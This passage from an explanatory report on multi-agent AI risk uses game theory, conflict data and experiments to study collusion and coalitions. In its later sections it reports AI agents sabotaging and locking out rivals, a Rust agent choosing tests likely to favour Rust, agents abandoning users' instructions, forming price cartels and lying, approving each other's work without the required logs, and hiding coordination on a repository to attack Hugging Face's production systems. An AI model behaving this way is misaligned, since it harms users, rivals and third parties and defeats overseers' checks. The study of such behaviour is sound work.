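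One example involves a shopper, a large retailer and the retailer's recommendation software. On groceries, the shopper wants convenience at a low price, and the software serves that goal fairly well by suggesting familiar items. Each pair's conflict value is 0.1, and misalignment among the three parties is 0.09. On household goods, the shopper wants to avoid impulse buying, while the software tries to increase the value of each checkout. The conflict value between those two is 0.9, and misalignment among the three parties is 0.42. The overall misalignment figure is 0.26, which is too high for groceries and too low for household goods.

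Averages can hide a serious conflict in this way even within one matter. On household goods, the shopper and the software score about 0.70, but the retailer and the software score only 0.25. Another example covers self-driving cars and pedestrians in eight kinds of traffic incident. If the two groups are equally large and their goals conflict completely, Kierans and colleagues' weights give a score of about 0.35 for collisions with pedestrians. The average over all eight kinds is about 0.11, because neither group cares much about most of the other incidents.

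A low score isn't necessarily good, either. If the sellers hijacked B1 and B2 so that both favoured high prices, misalignment on price among the seven agents would fall from 0.29 to zero. Listing principals and agents separately fixes this, because B1's company still wants low prices and its conflict with B1 then counts towards the score.

The numbers in these examples are assumptions. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that how to learn an agent's goals remains an open question. They also find it hard to define the matters when one depends on another. For example, S1 may accept a lower price in return for a later delivery date, and separate scores for price and delivery would not capture that trade-off.

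### Friends, enemies and unstable triangles

A signed graph is a network in which each link is either positive (friendship or alliance) or negative (hostility). In 1946 the psychologist Fritz Heider proposed that people tend to like those who share their attitude towards a third party and to dislike those who don't. *Structural balance in complex networks* (Vaccario, Górski and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Dorwin Cartwright and Frank Harary later put this idea into mathematical form. A triangle of three parties is balanced if the product of its signs is positive.

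| Links in the triangle | Saying | Balanced? |
|---|---|---|
| Three positive | My friend's friend is my friend | Yes |
| One positive, two negative | My enemy's enemy is my friend | Yes |
| Two positive, one negative | My friend's friend is my enemy | No |
| Three negative | My enemy's enemy is my enemy | No |

If every pair has a link and every triangle is balanced, the network must consist of one friendly group or two camps hostile to each other. This follows from sorting the network around any one member, with its friends in its camp and its enemies in the other. The triangles that include this member are balanced only if its friends are all friends with each other, its enemies are all friends with each other, and every friend is an enemy of every enemy. A two-camp model of security therefore assumes that every triangle is balanced.

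A network is balanced when its alliances and rivalries are consistent with one another, even if its members are in conflict. The platform's three sellers and two buyers form a perfectly balanced network on the general level of prices, with the sellers as a potential cartel on one side and their customers on the other.

The two-camp picture fails most plainly in triangles with two positive links. Suppose B1's company has long-term contracts with the firms behind S1 and S2. B1 gets on well with both sellers, but they compete for its next order. S2 is therefore S1's rival as well as a friend of its friend. This can last for years because B1 benefits from the competition.

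Any division of these three agents into camps misrepresents at least one relationship. If all three are in the same camp, the auditor may trust S2's complaint about S1 even though S2 stands to gain an order from it. If S1 and B1 are in one camp and S2 is in the other, the division leaves out the risk that B1 will show S1's confidential quote to S2 and ask for a better price. B1 would be doing what its company wants, so this leak can happen without any agent being hijacked.

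A weaker version of the theory, which the sociologist James Davis proposed in the 1960s, rules out only triangles with exactly two positive links. *Signed Networks in Social Media* (2010) explains that this drops the assumption that an enemy's enemy must be a friend. Friends of friends must still be friends, but there can be more than two camps. It therefore allows three sellers who are all rivals, but not S1, B1 and S2.

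The evidence for balance is mixed. *Structural Balance in Real-World Social Networks* (2024) lists studies that found it in email, trust and alliance networks, and others that did not. Craig Rawlings and Noah Friedkin, for example, found that among members of the same housing community, friends of friends tended to be friends, but enemies of enemies did not. In their review, Vaccario and colleagues conclude that the evidence is strongest for individual triangles and weakest for whole systems. A two-camp threat model relies on balance across the whole system.

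One agent's high rating of another may express respect for a superior rather than friendship. Suppose S1 rates S2 highly and S2 rates S3 highly. Balance theory predicts that S3 will think well of S1, but if the ratings record status, S3 should rank S1 below itself. *Signed Networks in Social Media* finds that predictions based on balance and on status often differ. Anyone who builds a graph from ratings or messages therefore has to decide what a link stands for, and *Nonparametric Inference for Balance in Signed Networks* (2024) recommends testing whether balance theory fits a network before using it.

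A single sign also omits how strong a relationship is and what it concerns. An operator could draw a separate graph for each issue, but these would not show deals in which an agent concedes on one issue to gain on another.

### Eighty armed groups in the Second Congo War

König, Rohner and colleagues (2017), in *Networks in Conflict*, added amounts to the signs. In their model, armed groups compete for a prize, such as territory or minerals, and each group's share depends on its strength relative to the others. The strength of group *i* is

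φᵢ = xᵢ + β Σⱼ a⁺ᵢⱼ xⱼ − γ Σⱼ a⁻ᵢⱼ xⱼ

Here xᵢ is group *i*'s own fighting effort. The term a⁺ᵢⱼ is 1 if *i* and *j* are allies and 0 otherwise, and a⁻ᵢⱼ is 1 if they are enemies and 0 otherwise. β measures how much an ally's effort helps, and γ measures how much an enemy's effort hurts. Each group chooses its own effort and bears the full burden of it, so allies are separate players. A strong ally makes a group stronger but also gives it a reason to fight less and rely on the ally's effort.

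König and colleagues estimated the two numbers from the war that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 1998. For each of 80 armed groups, they measured effort by the number of clashes the group took part in each year from 1998 to 2010. On average, a group had 2.4 allies and almost three enemies.

Simple correlations would be misleading, because each group's fighting is both a cause and a result of the others' fighting. The economists used rainfall to separate the two. In a wet year, farm work pays better, recruits are harder to find and roads turn to mud, so groups in the area fight less. If rain falls on a group's enemies but not on the group itself, a change in its fighting is probably a response to theirs.

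In the preferred estimates, a group took part in about eight more clashes for every 100 extra clashes involving its enemies (γ ≈ 0.083), and about 11 fewer for every 100 extra involving its allies (β ≈ 0.114). Fighting by neutral groups had no measurable effect. These results held in most of the checks, though they were more fragile with satellite estimates of rainfall than with rain-gauge data.

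A two-camp model can get the direction of a group's effect wrong. Using the same numbers, suppose group K is allied with both I and J, who are enemies. If K adds 100 units of effort, the strength of both I and J rises by 11.4. A two-camp model that puts K on I's side would predict that J's strength falls by 8.3. Anyone who relied on that prediction and armed K to weaken J would make J stronger.

Something close to this happened in Congo. Rwanda and Uganda both backed a rebel movement, the Rally for Congolese Democracy, against the Congolese government. The two countries then fell out, and fighting between their armies in and around Kisangani killed more than 600 civilians. The rebel movement split into one faction backed by Rwanda and another backed by Uganda. Balance theory would predict a break of this kind. It would also predict that Rwanda and Uganda would reconcile, since both were still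 enemies of the Congolese army, but they remained hostile for years.

König and colleagues estimated how features of each pair of groups affected the relationship between them. Two groups were more likely to be allies if they had enemies in common and less likely if they had allies in common. Rawlings and Friedkin found the reverse in the housing community. Without evidence from the setting in question, it is not safe for a threat model to assume that agents will ally because they share an enemy or an ally.

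The economists also used the model to estimate how outside intervention would have changed the amount of fighting. Removing the Rwandan-backed rebel faction, which accounted for 8.7 percent of the fighting, would have reduced the total by about 15 percent. Making peace between Rwanda and the Congolese army would have reduced the total by about 6 percent, although their direct clashes made up only 1 percent of the fighting. If every pair of enemies had become neutral, fighting would have fallen by 65 percent.

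Arms embargoes did little to reduce total fighting in the same calculations. A tenfold increase in one group's cost of fighting usually cut that group's activity by 40 to 60 percent, but other groups fought more. Targeting the best choice of group reduced the total by only about 3 percent, and some embargoes increased it.

All these figures assume that alliances and enmities stay the same after the intervention. König and colleagues also produced the following estimates without that assumption.

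| Groups removed | Share of fighting | Reduction if links stay fixed | Reduction if links can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 29 foreign groups | 28% | 27% | 41% |
| Rwanda, Uganda and their associates (10 groups) | 34% | 46% | 33% |
| Groups linked to the Hutu exodus from Rwanda (6) | 9% | 9% | 12% |
| All 16 groups with more than five enemies | 80% | 68% | 72% |

Removing the foreign groups works much better when links can change, because in the typical simulation the remaining groups have eight fewer enmities and eight more alliances. Removing Rwanda, Uganda and their associates works worse when links can change, because new enmities form and alliances dissolve among the groups left behind. A defender therefore can't assume that a fixed map of alliances gives a cautious estimate.

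König and colleagues advise caution about the exact results. The strength formula adds up allies' efforts, so it leaves out cases in which two allies achieve together what neither could alone. A count of clashes gives a skirmish the same weight as a major battle. The model also explains groups' effort much better than their choice of allies, since what a pair of groups stood to gain in the contest barely helped to predict whether they were allies. It explains little about why a coalition might break up while every member's preferences stay the same.

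### Three agents and one backend

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) shows that AI agents can end up in a similar situation. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, based its experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use. Three copies of one model each had to migrate the same backend, the part of a program that runs on a server, from Python to a different language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. At first, none of the agents knew that the others existed. Each model was tested in 120 four-hour runs.

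The three agents all wanted a working backend, but each wanted it in a different language. Suppose a working backend is worth 6 to a user if it is in the language they asked for and 2 if it is in another, while a broken one is worth nothing. For the winner and either loser, Kalai and Kalai's method splits the payoffs of 6 and 2 into a shared 4 each and a transfer of 2 from the loser to the winner. If the agents fight over the language and leave the backend broken, they lose the 4 each in a dispute over who receives the 2. When misalignment is measured separately for each issue, it is zero on whether the backend works and 1, the maximum, on its language. In a signed graph for the language alone, all three agents are enemies of one another.

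With every model Anthropic tested, agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they turned to sabotage. They locked one another out of accounts, repeatedly shut down rivals' programs, and disguised hostile code as another agent's work. This fits the pattern in Congo, where groups fought harder when their enemies did.

Anthropic sorted the runs by how the conflict ended:

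- **Force:** one agent took away the others' access.
- **Passivity:** all but one of the agents refused to continue.
- **Truce:** all three agreed to stop or to settle the matter in some other way.
- **No settlement:** the conflict was still going on when time ran out.

With Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. Anthropic attributes the difference partly to whether a model considers what the other agents are trying to do. In many of the successful runs, agents worked out that the others had conflicting instructions rather than hostile intentions. They apologised in shared files, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in.

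The 98 percent figure is based only on how runs ended. Some runs with Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview count as truces even though an agent first locked the others out and only later restored their access. A company whose service was down in the meantime may care more about the lockout than the apology. Anthropic also notes that more capable models can take forceful action faster, so a model that is better at the task isn't necessarily more restrained towards other agents.

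In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents settled the matter with a tournament that compared the application's performance in each language. In one, the Rust agent looked for tests that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be caught "metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents lost and conceded, abandoning their users' instructions.

By Anthropic's definition this was a truce, and it left the backend in better shape than four more hours of sabotage would have. But it was a different kind of failure for the users who had asked for Go and TypeScript, because their agents gave up the assignment in a contest those users hadn't approved, under rules a rival had helped choose. If the three users had been separate companies, two of them would have had good reason to question whether their agents were working for them. A truce that ends with a request for human help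 avoids this problem because it returns the choice of language to the users.

The experiment used copies of a single model on a task that only one of them could complete as instructed. Agents from different developers may be slower to recognise one another's motives, or less willing to accept a tournament's result. Many real conflicts leave more room for compromise than a choice between programming languages. A backend written in equal parts Rust, Go and TypeScript would probably satisfy nobody, whereas S1 and B1 can compromise on a price.

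## How coalitions form and why they break up

Suppose a hospital offers the platform's sellers a contract that will earn 90 in profit, and any two of S1, S2 and S3 can fill it. One seller can't supply enough, and a third adds no profit. Each seller wants as much of the 90 as it can get. The alliances can shift even though this goal stays the same, because whichever two sellers join up, the third can offer one of them a larger share.

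### Why every pact can be outbid

S1 and S2 first agree to take 45 each. S3 would get nothing, so it offers S2 50 and keeps 40. That leaves S1 with nothing, so it offers S3 45. Now S2 has nothing, and it can win S1 back by offering 50. The sellers can go on like this as long as they have time to bargain.

Game theorists analyse such cases with the core, which is the set of divisions of a joint gain that no group of players can improve on by leaving. Call the sellers' shares *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃. Any pair can earn 90 without the third seller, so a division is in the core only if every pair already gets at least that much:

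*x*₁ + *x*₂ ≥ 90, *x*₁ + *x*₃ ≥ 90, *x*₂ + *x*₃ ≥ 90

Adding the three conditions counts each seller's share twice, so the shares must total at least 270 / 2 = 135. The contract is worth only 90, so the core is empty. Even an equal split fails, because any two sellers could drop the third and take 45 each instead of 30.

Changes to the contract can make the core non-empty. If the job needs all three sellers, no smaller group can earn anything alone, and every division of the 90 is in the core. If every pair has to include S1, perhaps because it holds the only licence, the core contains only the division that gives S1 all 90, because S1 can replace S2 with S3 or the reverse. If a pair that leaves loses 30 in delays and penalties, it can earn only 60, so no pair gains by leaving an equal three-way split, which already gives any two sellers 60.

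The core accounts only for a group's immediate gain from leaving. When S3 offers S2 50 instead of 45, S2 gains by accepting, but S1 then has a strong reason to bid for S3, and S2 may end up with nothing. An arrangement is farsightedly stable if no group would leave after considering the further moves that leaving would set off. Versions of this idea differ in how cautious they assume the players are. Under the more cautious versions, S2 may turn down the 50, so a pact can last even though the core is empty.

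John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's older solution consists of the three divisions in which two sellers get 45 each and the third gets nothing. In any other division of the 90, at least two sellers have less than 45, and both would gain by pairing up on equal terms. A defender can therefore predict the terms of the eventual pact fairly well, but not which two sellers will make it.

### Stability when the shares are fixed

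In a hedonic game, agents care only about who is in their own group, and they don't bargain over shares. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) uses three tests of whether a grouping will last. A grouping is Nash-stable if no agent would rather move to another group or work alone. It is individually stable if no agent can gain by moving without making some member of the group it joins worse off. It is core-stable if no set of agents would all be better off forming a new group together.

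These tests can disagree. Suppose the sellers must share the hospital's 90 equally among whoever works on the contract.

| Who works together | Shares | Nash-stable? | Individually stable? | Core-stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 30 each | Yes | Yes | No, any two would gain by leaving together |
| S1 and S2 | 45, 45 and 0 | No, S3 would rather join | Yes, S1 and S2 would lose if S3 joined | Yes |
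| Nobody | 0 each | No | No | No |

A security team that checks only whether any agent wants to leave on its own would expect the group of three to last, and would miss that two members could leave together. The table also shows that bargaining over shares caused the instability in the original example. With equal shares, S3 can't offer S2 more than the 45 S2 already gets, so the pact between S1 and S2 holds. Colluders who can make secret side payments may therefore be easier to split than colluders bound by a simple rule such as equal shares.

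### A stability guarantee and its tests

Guo and colleagues apply hedonic games to language models. They score each agent on mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. A group's value is the average of its members' best scores on the three skills, minus a coordination penalty that rises faster than the group's size. The members share that value equally.

Guo and colleagues' main theorem guarantees that a Nash-stable grouping exists and that agents can reach it by moving one at a time. It requires that a more skilled member never makes a group less valuable than a less skilled one would, and that any move that benefits an agent also raises the total value of all the groups. It also requires that the largest difference in value an agent may misjudge is less than half the smallest difference between any two of its options. In the experiments that limit was about 0.04, but the agents' error margins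 were 0.14 for Claude 3, 0.15 for GPT-4 and 0.22 for Llama 3, so the guarantee covers none of the models tested, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge.

Their result for realistic agents is weaker. It gives a minimum probability of stability, which depends on how consistently an agent answers a repeated question. For their six agents, this minimum is 35 percent. They estimated one factor in the calculation, 0.90, from their experiments. Using the theory alone, that factor would be only 0.38, and the minimum would fall to about 15 percent.

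In the tests, the six agents formed groups to answer questions, with 400 trials for each method. When the prompt led agents through the groups' skills, costs and value per member, 73.2 percent of trials ended in a Nash-stable grouping. The figure was 58.4 percent with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, 41.8 percent when the prompt only asked for a preference, and 28.3 percent for random groups. With the best prompt, the share of stable groupings fell from 82.3 percent for four agents to 57.2 percent for ten.

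These percentages are a poor measure of stability because Guo and colleagues judged it by asking the agents whether they wanted to move. By the study's own formula, each agent earns more than 0.5 alone, less than 0.2 in any pair, and even less in larger groups. Every agent should therefore prefer to work alone, yet the groups had 2.1 members on average. Many groupings counted as stable even though their members had a reason to leave. The tests are better evidence that a structured prompt makes agents' answers steadier, which may still help predict what they will do.

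The model also puts each agent in exactly one group, which rules out partial alliances, such as S1 fixing prices with the other sellers while trading inflated ratings with B1. In a hedonic game, S3 wouldn't mind a pact between S1 and S2, but on the platform S3 could lose the hospital's contract because of it.

### When a price cartel holds

A price cartel lasts only if its members keep cooperating, but each member is always tempted to cheat. Suppose the three sellers can earn 90 per round, or 30 each, by keeping prices high. A seller that undercuts the others by a penny takes almost the whole 90. If all three compete, prices fall to cost and nobody earns anything.

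In a single round, competition is a Nash equilibrium, but it is not 3-resilient in Abraham and colleagues' sense, because all three sellers would gain by raising prices together. In 1987 the economists Douglas Bernheim, Bezalel Peleg and Michael Whinston proposed a less demanding standard, coalition-proof equilibrium, which counts a joint departure only if no smaller group among those departing would gain by departing again. Competition is coalition-proof because the plan to raise prices fails this test: a single seller would abandon the high price to earn 90 instead of 30.

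Repetition can make the same plan hold. Suppose the sellers keep prices high until someone cheats and compete forever afterwards. The discount factor, δ, is the weight a seller gives to profit one round later, so a steady 30 per round is worth 30 + 30δ + 30δ² and so on, which adds up to 30/(1 − δ). Cheating is worth 90 once and nothing after. Staying in the cartel is at least as good if

30/(1 − δ) ≥ 90, which means δ ≥ 2/3.

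With *n* equal sellers, a seller that defects takes the entire total once instead of 1/*n* of it every round, so the condition becomes δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*. Two sellers need a discount factor of at least 1/2, and eight need at least 7/8.

A discount factor also reflects the chance that the arrangement continues. If the sellers weight the next round at 0.9 and the platform has a 20 percent chance of closing each round, the effective factor is 0.72, which is enough to hold a cartel of three together. The cartel can still fail without any change in the sellers' goals. If a fourth seller joins, the required factor rises to 0.75 and the cartel can fail. A 30 percent chance of closure would break up the original three.

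Collusion is also harder to sustain when cheating takes longer to detect. If a secret discount goes unnoticed for two rounds, the cheat collects 90 twice, and the three sellers need a discount factor of about 0.82 to keep the agreement stable. A public price board helps buyers compare offers, but it has a drawback for the platform's operator because it also lets the sellers catch a cheat within one round.

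If agents are patient enough, a cartel is an equilibrium of the repeated game, but so is permanent competition. The arithmetic doesn't determine which one a group of agents will reach.

### Pricing games with language models

Anthropic ran a similar market with three to eight agents. They all paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, one of them warned in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board.

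The explicit agreements are stronger evidence of collusion than the matching prices. Anthropic doesn't report price levels for this game, and sellers in a fierce price war would also end up charging the same amount. The agents may also have matched prices partly because they are similar. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better by cooperating, Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy, then all defected at once and ruined their rewards. Larger cartels should be harder to sustain, and there is some sign of this among language models. In its review of earlier work, *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) reports that adding sellers reduced their collusion, though not steadily.

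Vending-Bench Arena, a test by the AI safety company Andon Labs, gives agents more time to make and break deals. Each model runs its own vending machine at the same location, which leads to price wars, according to Futurism. Early in 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 responded by forming a price-fixing cartel. In a later test, Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot's Kimi K3 competed for a simulated year and could email one another under pseudonyms (Vending Times, 2026).

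The three models bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. According to TechCrunch, as quoted in Reece (2026), Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, the others agreed, and Sol then cut its own price to $2.14. If the three had shared the customers equally at $2.15, each would have earned about 22 cents for every bottle sold at the location. A seller that took all the customers at $2.14 would have earned 64 cents, about three times as much. Vending Times counts two broken agreements by Sol, compared with 11 by Opus 5 and one by Kimi.

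Sol proposed a cartel in its emails but did not follow it when setting prices. An auditor who read only the emails would have reported a three-member cartel and missed that one member had already left. Because what agents discuss can differ from what they do, *Colosseum* (2026), a framework for auditing collusion, examines both.

According to Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anthropic traced Claude's behaviour in the Arena to two kinds of training, one specific to business tasks and one meant to make the model resistant to hostile agents. Anderson adds that the cartels, lies and threats disappeared when Anthropic left this training out for Opus 4.8. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) supports part of this. The testers found no deceptive or power-seeking behaviour, but Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less than earlier models did. It also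 made much less money than its predecessors in the version of the test without competitors.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 returned to deceptive negotiating tactics that Opus 4.8 had largely dropped. When the two models competed in the Arena with GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 started price collusion, and it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations. Training seems to affect how readily a model colludes, so an operator can't assume that a seller's agent will behave the same way after its developer updates the model.

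### Secret alliances that need two consents

Sellers in these markets had to come up with the idea of colluding on their own. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) tested what agents do when offered the means to collude. In a four-player game, one agent could accept or refuse a secret tool that the offer openly described as unfair to the others. If it accepted, it chose a partner, and the alliance took effect only if the partner also agreed. The two tools were a private message channel and a set of strategic hints for the allies.

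Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98 percent of the time. The other two, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused every offer. For four of the models, though, acceptance didn't always lead to an alliance.

| Model | Accepted the channel | Channel alliance formed | Accepted the hints | Hint alliance formed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 30% | 100% | 3% |
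| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 23% | 100% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 usually failed to collude because of the partner they chose. For the hints, they chose Claude in 97 and 95 percent of cases, respectively, and Claude always refused. Gemini nearly always chose GPT-4.1, which agreed. So an agent that refuses to collude can block a pact only if the would-be colluder picks it.

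This protection depended on the offer being described as unfair. When the offer still described private, exclusive access but no longer called it unfair, Claude accepted the channel every time and the hints 49 percent of the time. Qwen accepted the channel 58 percent of the time and the hints 90 percent. Four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, showed the same pattern. Under the same neutral wording, Qwen and Claude accepted harmless tools at most 37 percent of the time, so they weren't simply agreeing to everything. Somebody who wants to recruit an agent has no reason to call the offer unfair.

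Adding ethical concerns to the prompt reduced acceptance to 16 percent or less among the larger models, but three of the four smallest still accepted more than half the time. Removing the instruction to maximise survival and points cut GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints from 100 to 14 percent, but the model still accepted the channel every time.

Zeng and Rudzicz then had four small models keep playing with the tools. In Liar's Bar, players put cards face down and say what they are, and the next player may challenge the claim. Once two players had a private channel, their challenge rate fell from 97.6 to 30.7 percent and stayed low for the remaining games. Their average score per game tripled, from about 10 to 32, although they bluffed only slightly more often. About three-quarters of their messages included a promise not to challenge each other. The hints had told allies to spare their partners,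 so the channel results are better evidence that the models could work out such a deal themselves.

### Collusion without an offer

Agents can also begin colluding when nobody has offered them a tool and no rival stands to lose. In *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (2026), Xinrui Shi, Yanzhe Zhang and Diyi Yang had pairs of agents complete ten tasks in a row, such as testing code or querying a database, and check each other's work after each one. An agent could approve its partner's work only after reading the complete log of it. The logs averaged 5,289 characters, but the agents could exchange only 1,000 characters per task, so the rules required them to reject the work even though most of it was correct.

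Both agents in a pair approved work without the log at least once in 94 percent of the runs, across ten models. It became the normal practice in 79 percent. Rzeczpospolita's *Im dłużej i częściej agenty AI ze sobą kooperują*, a Polish newspaper report on the study, describes three routes to this result:

- **Open agreement:** the agents discussed the problem and agreed to approve each other's work. Pairs of Gemini 3.7 Flash did this in 90 percent of trials.
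- **Following a partner's lead:** one agent approved without the log and earned the reward, and the other then relaxed its own standard. This was typical of GPT-5.6 Luna, at 62.5 percent.
- **Parallel decisions:** each agent concluded separately that it could ignore the rule. This was the most common route for Claude Opus 4.6, at 68 percent.

Monitoring the agents' messages for a deal would catch the open agreements but could easily miss the other two routes.

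The reward explains much of the behaviour. Each agent earned 10 points for a verdict that matched the true quality of its partner's work. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used the same game with a model whose work was correct about 87 percent of the time. Approving blindly then earned 8.7 points on average, and following the rule earned 1.3. If a right verdict counts as +1 and a wrong one as −1, approving bad work would need an extra penalty of more than 11 for following the rule to score higher. The penalty needed increases as the agents become more competent.

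Points don't fully explain the collusion. Rzeczpospolita reports that when the researchers rewarded agents simply for approving, Gemini's rate of collusion fell from 72 percent to zero. Its agents were apparently willing to bend the rule only when they could treat that as judging the work correctly.

"Collusion" is a harsh word for some of this. The rule could be satisfied only by rejecting good work forever, and a human reviewer might also have settled for a summary. But the agents still defeated the purpose of the check, because they would have approved bad work the same way. An auditor in A's position, who has to sign off on records too long to read, could drift into the same habit.

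### What ends collusion

Under the cartel condition, collusion should stop when the agents no longer gain from it. Cahyono tested this with a version of the same game. He saved 45 pairs of agents, 15 for each of three models, once they had approved each other's work twice without the log. He then restarted each pair from that point with one change. The table shows how often both agents in a pair kept approving without the log.

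| Change | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Agents told that rewards had stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One agent replaced, rewards stopped | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One agent replaced, rewards continued | 33% | 79% | 49% |
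| Both agents' memories wiped, rewards stopped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs of agents that had never received a reward never colluded, so the incentive was necessary to start the collusion. Once started, it continued without the incentive because of what the agents remembered, such as their past approvals and the reasons they had given for them. Wiping all of these memories ended the collusion, but deleting only one part, such as the chat or the private notes, usually didn't.

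Replacing one agent reduced collusion to zero because the newcomer followed the rule, but the agent that stayed still approved unverified work in 56 to 99 percent of its own verdicts. When the rewards continued, the newcomer often learned to do the same. With GPT-6 Luna, collusion returned within five tasks in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer was a different model.

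Older pricing programs that learn by trial and error behave differently. Cahyono cites research in which their collusion broke down when they were paired with a new rival, because each program had adapted to one partner. The language models had learned something more general, that a summary was good enough, and they applied it to new partners too.

Removing the message limit that caused the collusion worked best. When Cahyono lifted it and planted faulty work, the agents that had been colluding approved that work in only 2 of 135 cases. Luo and colleagues instead kept the limit and trained an open model, Qwen3.6-27B, with rewards that depended on whether the agent had the evidence. The share of tasks on which both agents approved without the log fell from 65 percent to 1 percent. A trained agent also kept refusing when paired with an untrained one, so training one agent was enough to stop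 mutual approval, though the untrained partner's conduct didn't improve.

Cahyono selected pairs that had begun to collude within ten tasks, and slower pairs might stop colluding more easily. Even so, his results suggest that obvious responses may fail. The platform's operator could fine a price-fixing seller and replace its agent, but the cartel could re-form within days if the other two agents kept their memories and incentives.

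### From games to deployments

All these experiments made collusion easier than it would be in most businesses. The sellers in Anthropic's market had identical costs, and agents in the games usually had instructions to maximise profit or points, with no regulator watching. Cahyono tried to run his tests in two market games, but new agents had no habit of competing, so he had no competitive baseline to compare the colluders with. A high rate of collusion in such a market may therefore be due as much to the set-up as to the agents. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) similarly says that the Arena doesn't prove Opus 5 would behave the same way in a live business.

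Agents have nevertheless coordinated outside such games, with real victims. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working separately on a cybersecurity test had no channel provided by researchers, so they turned a software package repository into a shared message board. They used it to coordinate an attack on the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Anderson, OpenAI cleared the first message board without noticing what it was, and the agents eventually set up another. Some cited their peers' actions as a reason to continue. OpenAI had switched off some monitoring for the test and used models with weakened refusals, so the case shows that such coalitions can form but is weak evidence of how often they would form under normal safeguards.

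An attempt to reproduce one step of the incident suggests that such coalitions may be rare, at least with a weaker model. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) describes 1,152 runs in which four copies of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120b could find a request for help on a message board and post a solution. At least two agents read the request in 153 runs, but only four agents across all the runs posted a solution. That is about one run in 300, far below the rates in the pricing and checking games. Four cases are too few for a reliable estimate, but at that rate a company running a million such sessions would see about 3,500 cases.

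A change of wording took Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 0 to 100 percent, so the percentages from the games are a poor forecast for any particular deployment. The conditions behind them are more likely to carry over, because an operator can check them in its own system. The operator of the purchasing platform can find out whether a pact needs one particular seller, how long a secret discount stays hidden, and what the agents remember from one order to the next.

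## Coordination among copies of the same model

The seven agents on the purchasing platform each act for a different principal, but several could easily run on the same model. These copies, or instances, would share the same training and differ only in their instructions, their tools and what they have seen so far. The firm behind a seller's agent and the firm behind the auditor might not know they were using the same model.

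### One actor or many

Suppose every agent except S3 and P runs on one model. If the five copies count as separate actors, the operator's list of sets of agents that might act together stays the same, and the sound agents can still agree on a record of deliveries. If the copies count as one actor, the operator has to add a set containing all five. That set, the set of three sellers, and the set containing only P together cover all seven agents, so agreement is no longer guaranteed.

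An operator who counts five copies as separate actors may overlook a weakness they share, such as a hidden instruction that fools B1 and would probably fool B2. An operator who counts them as one actor loses useful witnesses, because the copy working for B1 still has a reason to report a false invoice from the copy working for S1. In Anthropic's migration test, three copies of one model sabotaged one another over a programming language, which a single actor would have had no reason to do.

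Copies of the same model probably share weaknesses more reliably than goals, since the weaknesses come largely from training and the goals largely from instructions. Analysts can therefore group all the copies together when modeling threats from faults in the model, and list them separately when modeling conflicts between principals. Listing them separately is less safe if the copies can communicate with one another, as several incidents in 2026 showed.

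### What ten reviewers are worth

Correlated failure occurs when several agents go wrong together because they share a model, a prompt or a source. Suppose three reviewers each miss 10 percent of the faults in a piece of software. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only 0.1 percent of the faults (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If the reviewers are identical, they all miss the same 10 percent, and the second and third catch nothing the first one missed.

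Most groups fall between these extremes. The correlation, ρ, is 0 if one reviewer's errors give no information about another's and 1 if the errors always match. Suppose each of *n* reviewers gives a score whose error has variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The error of the average score then has variance

σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The average of *m* independent scores would have variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent reviewers:

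m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten reviewers with ρ = 0.5 are equivalent to 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent reviewers. A hundred are equivalent to 1.98, and adding more can never raise the figure above 1/ρ, which is 2 here. Varying the reviewers enough to reduce the correlation to 0.1 makes the original ten equivalent to about 5.3, a far larger gain than adding ninety of the same kind.

The effective number measures how much noise averaging removes, but it can understate the chance that every reviewer misses a fault. Suppose the reviewers always reach the same verdict on half of all faults and judge the other half independently, which also gives a correlation of 0.5. If each reviewer misses 10 percent of faults, about 5 percent get past all of them, whether there are three reviewers or ten. Treating the ten as 1.8 independent reviewers would give an estimate of 1.5 percent.

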